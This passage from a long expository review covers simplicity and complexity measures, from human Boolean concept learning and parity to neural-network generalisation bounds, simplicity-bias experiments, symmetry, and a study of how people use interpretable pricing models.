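| III | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Middle |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | Middle |
| V | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | Middle |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 3 | 24 | Hardest |

A rule's symmetry count is 48 divided by the number of positions that groups of its type can occupy, because the 48 symmetries move its positive group to each of those positions equally often. A type VI group has only two possible positions, the corners with an even number of 1s and the corners with an odd number, so 48/2 = 24 symmetries preserve it. The six types have 6, 6, 24, 8, 24 and 2 positions, which add up to the 70 possible groups.

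Parity is therefore the simplest of the six rules by cube symmetry and the most complex by formula length in AND, OR and NOT. Adding one word to the language makes parity simpler than types III and IV. As with the symmetric rules on seven bits, symmetry shortens the description only for someone who already knows the symmetries, and people in the experiment had to discover them.

The effect of the language on formula length grows quickly with the number of features. *The complexity of formula minimization* uses parity as its simplest example of a function that is much shorter to write with exclusive-or. For ten features, a formula that lists every positive object contains 512 × 10 = 5,120 mentions of features, while one with exclusive-or contains ten.

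### A symmetry measure that ranks parity last

A different choice of transformations brings symmetry much closer to the human results. Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, changes one feature of every positive object and counts how many of the objects are still in the positive group. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the fractions that stay when the first, second and third features change, the rule's invariance is

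$$\Phi=\sqrt{p_1^2+p_2^2+p_3^2},$$

and its structural complexity is the size of the positive group divided by Φ + 1. In type II, changing a or b moves every positive object out of the group, while changing c moves none. The fractions are 0, 0 and 1, so Φ = 1 and the complexity is 4/2 = 2. In type VI any single change turns an even number of 1s into an odd number, so Φ is zero and the complexity is 4, the highest of the six.

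Changing a single feature is a reflection, one of the cube's 48 symmetries. Unlike the count of 24, Vigo's measure uses only three of these symmetries and gives partial credit when some of the objects stay in the set. Parity's score depends on which three are used. If each transformation changed two features instead of one, the number of 1s would stay even and parity would get a perfect score.

| Type | One-feature changes that keep a positive object in its group (of 12) | Two-feature changes that do (of 12) | Vigo's invariance Φ |
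|---|---|---|---|
| I | 8 | 4 | 1.41 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 0.87 |
| IV | 6 | 6 | 0.87 |
| V | 4 | 6 | 0.71 |
| VI | 0 | 12 | 0 |

One argument for using single changes is psychological. If changing a feature never matters, a learner can ignore that feature, which makes the task smaller. Knowing that two simultaneous changes cancel out is much less helpful to a learner still looking for the rule. This argument is about learners and doesn't follow from the geometry of the cube.

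The formula for Φ also affects the ranking. By a plain count of one-feature changes, types III and IV score 6 and type II scores only 4, so type II should be harder than both. Squaring the fractions reverses this, because it gives more weight to one feature that never matters than to three that matter half the time. Vigo assumes that a single complete invariance helps learners more than several partial ones. Without that assumption, his choice of transformations would still put type VI last but would not give the classical order.

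### How well the theories fit

Six types are too few to separate theories that all predict roughly the same order. Feldman tested 41 types of rule, with three or four features and two to four objects in the smaller group. He showed all the examples and non-examples on one screen, for 20 seconds when the smaller group had four objects, and then asked people to classify each object from memory. For the 35 types with groups of unequal size, he also ran a second version in which the larger group was the positive one, bringing the total to 76 versions. People found these second versions harder.

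| Theory | Difficulty depends on | Variance explained, 41 types | Variance explained, 76 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean complexity, Feldman's lengths | Formula length | 45% | About 50%, with an added term for which group is positive |
| Boolean complexity, closer to the true minimum | Formula length | 42% | – |
| Categorical invariance | One-feature changes and group size | 64% | 42% |
| Algebraic complexity | Simpler regularities that make up the rule | – | About 50% |
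| Mental models | Separate cases a person must keep in mind | – | 57% |

Vigo calculated the figures for the 41 types. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird support the mental-model theory, under which a learner merges cases by dropping features that make no difference. Type I then reduces to one case and type VI to four. The theory's lead in the table is small. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that algebraic complexity, a later proposal by Feldman, still explains some variance that mental models do not.

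The 50% overstates how well formula length does compared with invariance. Almost 20 percentage points of it come from which group is positive, which Boolean complexity can't account for because it is the same for a rule and its opposite. Vigo's measure includes the size of the positive group, so it predicts an effect of this kind without an added term. But all these percentages describe how well a theory fits data that were mostly available when the theory was proposed, so they are weaker evidence than predictions for new rules would be.

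Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, compared the theories on Vigo's newer data from students sorting pictures of flasks. They added their own measure, which is how uncertain a person remains about an object's group when they know only some of its features. For rules with four features and four positive objects, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.91 with human difficulty, against 0.86 for a later version of Vigo's theory and 0.79 for Boolean complexity. For rules with four features and two positive objects, Vigo's theory matched the order of difficulty perfectly, while the other two measures reached 0.8. No theory was best for every family of rules.

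### When the human order changes

The order of difficulty for humans also varies. Pape and colleagues describe a second order, from easiest to hardest I, IV, III, V, II, VI, which they consider more general than the classical one. Adults showed this order when the features were hard to separate by eye, such as the brightness, hue and saturation of a colour. Monkeys and young children also found type II harder than the other intermediate types, but those studies support only part of the order, because the monkey study averaged types III to V and the study of children left out types V and VI.

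Their uncertainty measure can produce either order. Before a person sees any features of an object, there is one bit of uncertainty about its group. In type II, knowing one feature doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Knowing both a and b removes it, but knowing either of the other two pairs doesn't reduce it. Summed over seeing zero, one and two features, the total uncertainty is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 bits if the person looks at the best pair, and averages 1 + 1 + 0.67 = 2.67 bits if the pair is chosen at random.

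Using the best features at each stage gives the six types totals of 1, 2, 2.31, 2.31, 2.31 and 3, which produce the classical order. Averaging over all choices of features gives 2, 2.67, 2.37, 2.31, 2.60 and 3, which produce the second order. The two versions explain 83% and 97% of the variance in error rates from the corresponding experiments, though each figure rests on only six points. The explanation is plausible because adults who can easily separate the features can concentrate on the two that matter. Parity comes last in both orders because no choice of two features gives any information about the group without the third.

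Adults don't always find type II easier than types III to V, even when the features are separable. Morgan and Johansen (2020), in *Comparing methods of category learning*, taught students types I, II, V and VI with pictures of rocket ships. In the first experiment, the ships differed in wing width, stripe length and booster size. The second used features that are easier to put into words, namely blue or green stripes, pointed or rounded cones, and wide or narrow wings. In both experiments, students who learned by sorting the ships found type I easiest and type VI hardest, but types II and V did not differ significantly in difficulty.

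The easier words improved learning of types I, II and VI, and the improvement for type V was marginal. Earlier work reviewed by Morgan and Johansen also found that how easily people can name the features affects how well they learn types II and IV, and can reverse which of the two is easier. Pape and colleagues summarise a study by Kurtz and colleagues in which people were likely to show an advantage for type II if they were told to look for rules, but not if the instructions were neutral. Some people learned type II very quickly and others slowly, so an average order may describe few individuals. Type I is consistently the easiest and type VI the hardest.

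A person can learn type VI without memorising all eight objects, for example by remembering one object and its group, then counting the features in which a new object differs from it. The new object is in the same group if it differs in two features, and in the other group if it differs in one or three. In the second rocket experiment most students never learned type VI, but 21% of those who did stated a rule of this kind. Some people can find and use this short description of parity, so its length alone cannot explain why most people find parity difficult.

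### Which logic do people use?

If people prefer short descriptions, the order in which they learn rules is evidence about their mental language. A language in which exclusive-or adds the same length as AND fits that order badly, because it makes parity easier than "at most one feature is 1". But each use of exclusive-or might add an extra w to the length of the formula. Type II would then have length 2 + w, type V 3 + w and type VI 3 + 2w, unless a formula without exclusive-or is shorter. Any w between 1 and 2 gives the classical order. At w = 1.5, types I to VI have lengths 1, 3.5, 4, 5, 4.5 and 6.

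This is weak evidence for such a language, because the weight on exclusive-or is adjustable and there are only six types to fit. But it does show that the failure of equal weights isn't enough to rule out exclusive-or as a mental operation. The second human order is a more serious problem because no weight can reproduce it. The weighted length of type II is never more than 4, and that of type IV is always 5. A theory based on formula length would need to change something other than the weight, such as how easily a learner can separate the features.

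People's own descriptions suggest that the list of operations should be longer. In experiments by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, participants worked out how three switches controlled a light, and only 2% of the descriptions were minimal formulas in AND, OR and NOT. Many used numbers or relations such as "in the same position". Every theory had predicted that one rule would be hard, but participants found it easy because they could say that the light comes on when the switches are all on or all off. That rule takes six mentions in the formula language.

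Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2010), in *Beyond Boolean logic*, report an experiment in which people learned concepts about sets that simple Boolean logic cannot represent. *Quantification and the language of thought* proposes that people generalise over objects ("every object in the group") more readily than over features ("every feature of the object"), and supports this with a learning experiment inspired by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. If so, this may partly explain why parity is hard, because "an even number of its features are 1" is a statement about an object's features. Neither study settles which set of basic operations fits human learning best, so a formula's length is still only a hypothesis about how simple people find the rule.

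### Parity in neural networks

Some networks have the same difficulty with parity as people. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird note that two networks, ALCOVE and SUSTAIN, predict the classical order. Psychologists built them to model human category learning, so their predictions are little evidence about networks in general. ALCOVE also explains only 21% of the variance in Feldman's 76 versions, according to figures Vigo cites.

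An ordinary network can represent parity very compactly. If s is the number of 1s among the three features, three rectified linear units are enough:

$$\max(0,s)-2\max(0,s-1)+2\max(0,s-2)$$

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The difficulty is in finding such weights by training.

To see why, write the two values of each feature as +1 and −1, and do the same for the two groups. Every rule is then a weighted sum of single features, products of two features and the product of all three. With 0 written as +1 and the positive group as +1, type IV is

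$$\tfrac12(a+b+c)-\tfrac12\,abc.$$

For each of the six types, the squares of the weights add up to 1, so they give the share of the rule that comes from each kind of term. Single features account for all of type I, 75% of type IV, 50% of type III and 25% of type V. They account for none of type II, which is a product of two features, or type VI, which is the product of all three. A learner that relied on single features first, then pairs, then all three together would find the types increasingly hard in the order I, IV, III, V, II, VI, which is the same as the second human order.

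For one idealised network, theory also gives how fast each kind of term is learned relative to the others. The network has a single hidden layer of rectified linear units, so wide that no individual weight moves far during training. It starts from standard random weights and trains on all eight objects. Its error in the single-feature terms shrinks about 4 times as fast as its error in the pairs, and about 14 times as fast as its error in the triple product. The network does learn parity on three features, but much later than type I. Narrower networks, whose weights move further, may have different ratios.

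With more features, the problem becomes much worse if the network also has to discover which of them count. Suppose that there are n features and that the answer is the product χ of some unknown subset of them. For squared error and a network output f, the slope that gradient descent follows for a weight w is

$$2\,\mathrm{E}\!\left[f\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right]-2\,\mathrm{E}\!\left[\chi\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right],$$

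where E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on which subset is correct. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and their products are uncorrelated with one another. The squares of E[χ ∂f/∂w], added up over all the subsets, therefore equal the average of (∂f/∂w)². For a typical subset, the squared signal is only a 1/2ⁿ share of that average.

With 30 features, the share is about one part in a billion. A step that uses m random examples has sampling noise with a variance of roughly 1/m of the same average, so the signal is lost in the noise unless m is around a billion. A parity rule on just three of the 30 features is far easier to learn, because there are only 4,060 such rules and the signal can be correspondingly larger. The calculation covers only gradient descent, and only a step from weights that contain no information about the subset. Other methods can be much faster.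 For example, solving the examples as a system of equations modulo 2 usually identifies the subset from a few dozen examples if the data contain no errors. In a language with a parity operation, any of these rules takes only 30 bits to describe, one for each feature to mark whether it belongs to the subset.

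## Testing whether a measure predicts generalisation

A network may fail to learn the correct function even when that function has a short description, as with parity. Predicting performance on new data from a measure of simplicity requires either a theorem that relates the measure to the generalisation gap or experiments showing that the two are correlated.

### What finite capacity guarantees

For capacity, the theorem is the classical one about simple model classes. Stated exactly, a class H has a uniform guarantee if, for every tolerance ε and failure rate δ, there is a sample size m such that, whatever the distribution D,

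$$\mathrm{Prob}\big[\,|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } h \text{ in } H\,\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

for samples S of at least m examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class has this property if and only if its capacity is finite. The words "for every h" matter because training picks its function after seeing the sample, and a guarantee for one function named in advance would not cover that choice.

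Finite capacity is necessary. If a class has infinite VC dimension, then for any sample size m there are 100m points that the class can label in every possible way. Let the distribution D draw from these points with equal probability, and give each point a fixed label. A sample of m examples covers at most 1% of the points, so some function in the class is right on every sampled point and wrong on all the others. That function has zero training error and a true error of at least 99%.

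This argument is about the worst-case distribution and function. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a class with no guarantee can still generalise well on particular kinds of data. Large neural networks turned out to be an example.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random category to every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They then trained standard networks on these images with the same settings they had used with the original categories.

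| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

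All four networks also fitted the true labels perfectly. For Inception, the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The model class was the same both times, so its VC dimension and number of parameters cannot explain the difference. The usual techniques for discouraging complex solutions cannot explain it either, since random cropping and weight decay raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

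Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no uniform guarantee can cover a procedure that fits noisy data perfectly. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, even the best possible classifier disagrees with 10% of new labels. A model with no training errors therefore has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error and its error on new data, however much data it is trained on. Under a uniform guarantee, that gap would shrink towards zero as the training data grew.

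The experiment also provides a test for other measures. If a measure has the same value for a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels, it can't explain why only the first generalises. A measure of the function class always fails this test because both networks belong to the same class, but a measure of the individual function may pass.

### A bound for individual functions

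Description length passes. For one function chosen before the data arrive, the probability that its training error is more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of examples. To cover many functions at once, divide the permitted failure rate δ among them. Function h gets the share δP(h), where the weights P(h) are fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all the functions together,

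$$L_D(h)\;\le\;L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, by Andrew Gordon Wilson, applies this bound to description length. If a code describes h in b bits and every description marks its own end, then P(h) = 2^(−b) is a valid choice, which makes ln(1/P(h)) equal to b ln 2. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, true error can exceed training error by at most the following amounts.

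| Length of the description | Limit on the excess |
|---|---|
| 1,400 bits | 0.10 |
| 8,000 bits | 0.24 |
| 144,000 bits | 1.00 |
| 52,780,864 bits (every weight of the small Inception network at 32 bits) | 19.1 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the last two rows are uninformative. This bound is informative for Inception only if the network's function can be described in less than a tenth of a bit per weight. Such compression is sometimes possible. Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues that bounds the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

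Random labels make this compression impossible. Specifying 50,000 random choices among ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, and almost no set of random labels has a much shorter description. A function that reproduces the labels can't have a much shorter description either, because the labels can be recovered from the function and the images. The limit is therefore above 1, which is appropriate for a network whose true gap is 0.9.

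The bound holds only if the code is fixed before the training data arrive. Otherwise, someone could design a code after training that describes the finished network in one bit, and the formula would give a limit of 0.006 even if the network had memorised random labels. The bound is also only an upper limit on the gap, so a network that compresses to 4,000 bits may still have a larger gap than one that compresses to 8,000.

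### Weakening the simplicity bias

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of networks' preference for simple functions to test whether this preference makes them generalise. The published version appeared in 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

They studied yes/no rules on seven bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such rules, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and their network, with ten layers and 40 units per hidden layer, can express all of them. They scored a rule's complexity K by writing its 128 answers as a string in a fixed order and applying a Lempel–Ziv measure. They also drew 100 million sets of random weights to estimate the *prior* P(f), the probability that an untrained network with random weights computes the rule f.

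The spread of the random weights, σ_w, controls the bias. In networks whose units have a smooth S-shaped response (tanh), raising σ_w moves the network from an ordered to a chaotic regime. Differences between similar inputs shrink from layer to layer in the ordered regime and grow in the chaotic one, so a chaotic network often gives similar inputs unrelated outputs.

At σ_w = 1, P(f) fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network was about as likely to compute a rule of low complexity as one of high complexity. At σ_w = 8, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule, but there are so many more complex rules that random networks nearly always computed one of those. If P(f) fell only slightly more slowly than 2^(−K), as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability of rules with complexity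 K would grow as 2^(0.1K), and rules with K = 130 would together be 1,024 times as likely as rules with K = 30.

The researchers then trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no training errors, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each target rule. On simple targets, the σ_w = 1 networks generalised much better than the σ_w = 8 networks. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ rules that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

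Mingard and colleagues tested whether the prior was responsible, rather than something else that changes with σ_w. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For 64 examples, that is about 1 in 850 if the rule is wrong on 10% of inputs and 1 in 100 million if it is wrong on 25%. The researchers multiplied the prior probability of each complexity by the average of (1 − ε)^m for the five most accurate rules at that complexity. The result closely matched how often trained networks ended up with rules of each complexity, at both values of σ_w, although the calculation doesn't model gradient descent.

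In another experiment they discarded every rule more complex than a cap. When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learners typically could not fit the training data. As the cap rose above the target's complexity, the uniform learner's error grew in proportion, while the error of the σ_w = 1 network barely changed. A strong enough preference for simple rules can therefore produce the generalisation that classical theory attributes to a small model class.

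Networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10 also generalised worse as σ_w rose. For the digits, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank when the researchers corrupted 25% or 50% of the labels to make the target more complex. In these experiments they used a different complexity measure, an estimate of how densely the network's decision boundaries are packed, and could not repeat the full probability calculation.

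In the *Peer Review File*, one referee called the seven-bit setting "extremely unrealistic". The researchers replied that larger networks behave the same way and that physicists learned about magnetism from a similarly simplified model. This answers the objection about network size better than the objection about data. It is also somewhat unclear which property they varied. Neighbouring rows in an ordered table of inputs tend to share most of their bits, so a smooth rule, which treats similar inputs alike, has long runs of equal answers and a low Lempel–Ziv score. Other complexity measures gave similar results, but the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a short description from that of smoothness. It is still better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the bias and kept the architecture, data and training method the same.

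They also claim only to explain why high-capacity networks generalise at all. They treat the question of why one working network generalises better than another as separate, and expect its answer to involve biases other than simplicity.

### Symmetry and data efficiency

Building a symmetry into a network makes its model class smaller, so classical theory applies directly. The class of all yes/no rules on seven bits has a VC dimension of 128, while the class of rules that ignore the order of the bits has a VC dimension of 8. A learner restricted to the smaller class can identify the rule from eight examples, one for each possible number of ones. If the symmetry is slightly wrong, however, the restricted learner makes errors that more data cannot remove. The altered majority vote described earlier has one exception for each number of ones from 1 to 6. The restricted learner must give the same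 answer to every input with the same number of ones, so it will always get at least six of the 128 inputs wrong.

This advantage might disappear when data and computing power are plentiful, because a large network could learn the symmetry anyway. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared equivariant and ordinary transformers on predicting how rigid bodies interact. The equivariant models needed less data, but the ordinary models caught up when trained for long enough on transformed copies of the examples. When both used the same amount of computation, the equivariant models performed better at every amount tested.

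Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of equivariant architectures grows with scale in networks that predict the energies and forces of atoms. Error fell as a power of the amount of computation. It fell faster for equivariant architectures, and faster still for those with richer equivariant representations. For example, if one model's error falls as computation to the power −0.2 and another's as computation to the power −0.3, a thousandfold increase in computation divides the first error by about 4 and the second by about 8.

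Both studies are about physical systems with known, exact symmetries. They are good evidence for building in symmetry in such cases, but weaker evidence about photographs or text, where the symmetries are approximate or unknown. Wilson reports that, on molecules, a soft preference for rotational symmetry did as well as a hard constraint, and that it did much better on data with only an approximate symmetry or none.

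Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, tested a soft preference for symmetry in particle physics. He trained networks to identify which kind of particle had produced a jet, the spray of particles that detectors record after a collision. He penalised one set of networks whenever their answer changed under a change of velocity, which should make no difference according to special relativity. On the two kinds of jet used in training, accuracy was 94.0% with the penalty and 94.2% without. When he replaced one kind with jets from a similar but unfamiliar particle, accuracy was 78.4% with the penalty and 76.6% without. For a very different particle, it was 54.1% with the penalty and 52.6% without.

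These gains are small, and each model was trained only three times. More strikingly, a much lower score on another measure of complexity did not predict better accuracy on familiar jets. The total curvature of the training loss, which Glowacki uses as this measure, was only 12% as large in the penalised network as in the other, yet accuracy on familiar jets barely changed.

Networks can also learn a symmetry in some cases without extending it to others. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) rotated handwritten digits to eight equally spaced angles and trained networks on all the resulting images except the upright ones of one digit. A person who had noticed that rotation never changes a digit's label would recognise the missing images. Three standard types of network, including a convolutional network and a vision transformer, did far worse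 on them than on ordinary test images, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

Performance improved when the researchers used more angles. Their theory, which treats networks as infinitely wide, explains why. The networks classify a new image by its similarity to the training images, and the architecture determines how similarity is measured. With 8 angles, the nearest training image of the same digit is 45° away, and an upright image of another digit may be closer by that measure. With 36 angles, it is only 10° away. The networks succeed when the poses are close together and the classes far apart, but they have not learned rotation as a general rule. For that, the symmetry would have to be built into their architecture.

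A network could be almost perfectly invariant to rotation on nine digits and fail on the tenth, so a symmetry score predicts performance only for classes and poses like those used to measure it.

### Correlations across many networks

Researchers can also train many networks, calculate a measure for each, and check whether the measure ranks the networks by generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, did this with more than 40 measures and more than 10,000 convolutional networks. They varied seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and weight decay, and trained each network to the same training loss.

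Jiang and colleagues' basic score was Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A score of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are ranked correctly. This score can mislead if one setting affects both the measure and the generalisation gap. A measure that recorded only a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in just one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth measure scored only 0.11 on this stricter test.

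Many measures based on the size of the weights did worse than chance, because smaller norms went with larger generalisation gaps. Measures of *sharpness*, meaning how much perturbing the weights raises the training loss, did best overall. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) later looked at the worst case as well as the average. Sharpness-type measures again had the best average, but many measures failed completely for at least one pair of groups of networks.

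The theorem that links minimum weight norm to program length concerns the smallest norm among all networks that compute a function, so the poor results for norms don't contradict it. Weight decay may also still be useful, because penalising a quantity can improve a particular network even if that quantity ranks different networks badly.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) presents a new version of sharpness that correlated with the generalisation gap more strongly than other versions did. However, the measure has an adjustable parameter, and the reported figures use whichever value gave the highest correlation, so they overstate how well the measure would predict the gap for new networks.

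Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the random-label experiment) proposed the *effective degree* in their work on polynomial representations. They record a network's output as its input moves in a straight line from one data point to another, fit a polynomial to that curve, and add up the sizes of the coefficients, each multiplied by its degree. Coefficients of 0.3 at degree 1 and 0.1 at degree 3 give 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Across 27 combinations of settings for an image network trained on CIFAR-10, effective degree correlated more strongly with the gap than sharpness or weight norm did. For a set of fine-tuned image models, effective degree correlated positively with the gap, but sharpness, which had performed best in 2019, correlated negatively, the wrong direction for predicting it.

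Zhang and colleagues also penalised effective degree during training, which improved generalisation on images, text and reinforcement learning. This independently supports the measure, though a penalty can also improve generalisation by changing how training proceeds.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suggest that measures may predict generalisation poorly because they reduce a network to a single number. Jiang and colleagues had tested two formulas that combine sharpness with weight norm, which scored only 0.36 and 0.40. Cheng and colleagues kept the two quantities separate. A network that is lower than another on both should have the smaller generalisation gap, and they make no prediction when it is lower on one but higher on the other. They counted how often the predictions were wrong for sixteen pairs of measures.

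Suitable pairs of sharpness and complexity measures predicted generalisation well across many architectures, datasets and training methods. Sharpness was usually a better predictor when measured with large perturbations of the weights rather than tiny ones. The most reliable complexity measure was the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, which depends on the function the network computes and not on how the weights encode it. For some groups of networks, no pair explained generalisation well.

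One reason for caution is that leaving out the pairs of networks with conflicting scores removes the hardest comparisons. Another is that the size of the outputs partly measures confidence. Doubling every output doubles this score without changing the predicted labels, and it typically increases the loss on test examples the network gets wrong. Since Cheng and colleagues define the gap by loss, some of the measure's success may come from detecting overconfidence.

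### Does simplicity explain generalisation?

Researchers who explain deep learning by simplicity show that training favours some property of individual functions, such as a small norm or low Kolmogorov complexity, and call that property simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this label hides a crucial assumption about the data, that favouring the property helps generalisation.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider two kinds of theorem that might justify this step. Bounds based on weight norms use the norm to define a class of functions and then cover every function in it, so they are about classes rather than individual functions. They are also usually uninformative for networks that fit their data perfectly. The description-length bound applies to individual functions, but it is tight only if a function with a short description, in a code chosen beforehand, fits the data. Whether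 such a function exists depends on the problem.

Generalising requires some assumption about the data. In the seven-bit experiment, 64 training labels leave 2⁶⁴ ways to label the other 64 inputs. Averaged over all of these, every learner gets exactly half of the remaining labels right. Any accuracy that a preference for simple rules adds on simple targets must therefore be lost on complex ones.

Wilson accepts this and argues that real data are simple in the relevant sense. The main evidence comes from *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), which he co-wrote with Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues. They used trained networks to compress the labels of many datasets, counting the bits needed to describe the network and to correct its predictions. For most datasets, the result was far shorter than a plain list of the labels, which would be practically impossible if the labels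 were random.

They also turned tables of data, such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. Convolutional networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, but the tables had no such structure. The networks still generalised well, and the description-length bound came close to their test error.

Language models showed a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its shortest formula got longer. The larger models gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller ones did. GPT-2 models with random weights also favoured simple, repetitive sequences, so training on human text can't be the only cause.

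The two sides disagree more about what counts as an explanation than about the mathematics. If an engineer compresses a network to 8,000 bits using a code fixed in advance, the generalisation bound holds as long as training and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. It doesn't require the world to be simple. To that extent, Wilson's position is supported by a theorem that applies to an individual function.

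But Herrmann's objection to Occam algorithms applies here too, because the theorem doesn't require the function to be simple in any ordinary sense. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of choosing among 100 million models with 20,000 validation examples. Each model needs a 27-bit label, and the bound limits the gap between validation and test error to about 0.024 with 99% confidence (they quote a looser 0.034). This holds however complicated the models are. Ordinary simplicity helps only because codes that people choose in advance tend to give simple functions short labels.

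Sterkenburg and colleagues are therefore right that an explanation also needs a reason why functions with short labels fit real data. Goldblum and colleagues provide evidence that they often do, but don't explain why. The world itself may be simple, or people may collect and annotate data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. Alternatively, each field may have its own kind of regularity, in which case the best bias might differ between images and tables.

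### When a simplicity bias does harm

Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues (2025), who found that the bias of standard networks with rectified linear units is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, including learning from tables. This supports the third possibility. It is also compatible with the airline-delay result, because a network can do far better than chance on a table and still do worse than it would with a different bias.

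A preference for simplicity can also be too strong. In the seven-bit experiment, the σ_w = 1 networks typically settled on a rule simpler than the target. This did little harm when the target was simple, but the researchers warn that a much stronger bias would make complex targets hard to find. Similarly, it is a mistake to impose a symmetry that the task doesn't have. A classifier that is exactly invariant to rotation must give a 6 and an upside-down 6 the same label, so it can't reliably tell a 6 from a 9. Glowacki used a soft penalty because particle detectors don't respond equally to all directions and speeds, so their data break a symmetry that the underlying physics obeys.

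The harm is hardest to notice when the training data are unrepresentative. Suppose a network has to learn majority vote on seven bits, but the first bit agrees with the majority in every training example. The rule "answer with the first bit" fits the training data perfectly. Its table is 64 noes followed by 64 yeses, which is much simpler than the table for majority vote, so a learner that prefers simple rules will choose it. It gets 44 of the 128 possible inputs wrong. The description-length bound does not apply here, because the new examples do not come from the distribution that produced the training set.

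## Testing whether a measure predicts human understanding

Anyone with a test set can calculate a model's generalisation gap. Human understanding has no comparable number, so researchers give people a model and a task and record how well they do. The choice of task matters because people who do well at one task may do badly at another.

A formula might price a New York apartment at $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. A person who understands it should be able to do four things.

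1. Predict its output. For one bathroom and 925 square feet, the formula gives $1,015,000. Researchers call this forward simulation.
2. Say what would change the output. Adding a bathroom raises the price as much as adding 350 square feet. This is counterfactual simulation.
3. Notice its mistakes. The formula adds $700,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment if it has three bathrooms instead of one, which is hard to believe.
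4. Use it well, by making better estimates of real prices with the formula than without it.

Researchers often also ask people how easy a model is to understand, or how confident they are in it. The answers measure how well people feel they understand the model, which may not match how well they perform.

### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this formula in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side. The researchers randomly gave each person either no model or one of four versions of a linear model, which used two or eight features and had visible or hidden coefficients. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction for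 all but one apartment. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the model was presented.

People who could see the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. With eight features, the people who could see the coefficients made the largest errors of the four groups. The researchers had not planned the analysis that showed this, but the second experiment gave the same result. One plausible reason is that working out a prediction takes eight multiplications instead of two.

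Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On typical apartments, people's estimates differed from the model's predictions about as much with the visible two-feature model as with the hidden eight-feature model. On average, both groups would have made better estimates by copying the model. Still, people who had a model made better estimates than people who had none.

Seeing a model's coefficients made people worse at catching a mistake. Both models predicted about $1.5 million for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to that figure than those who could not. The number of features made no significant difference.

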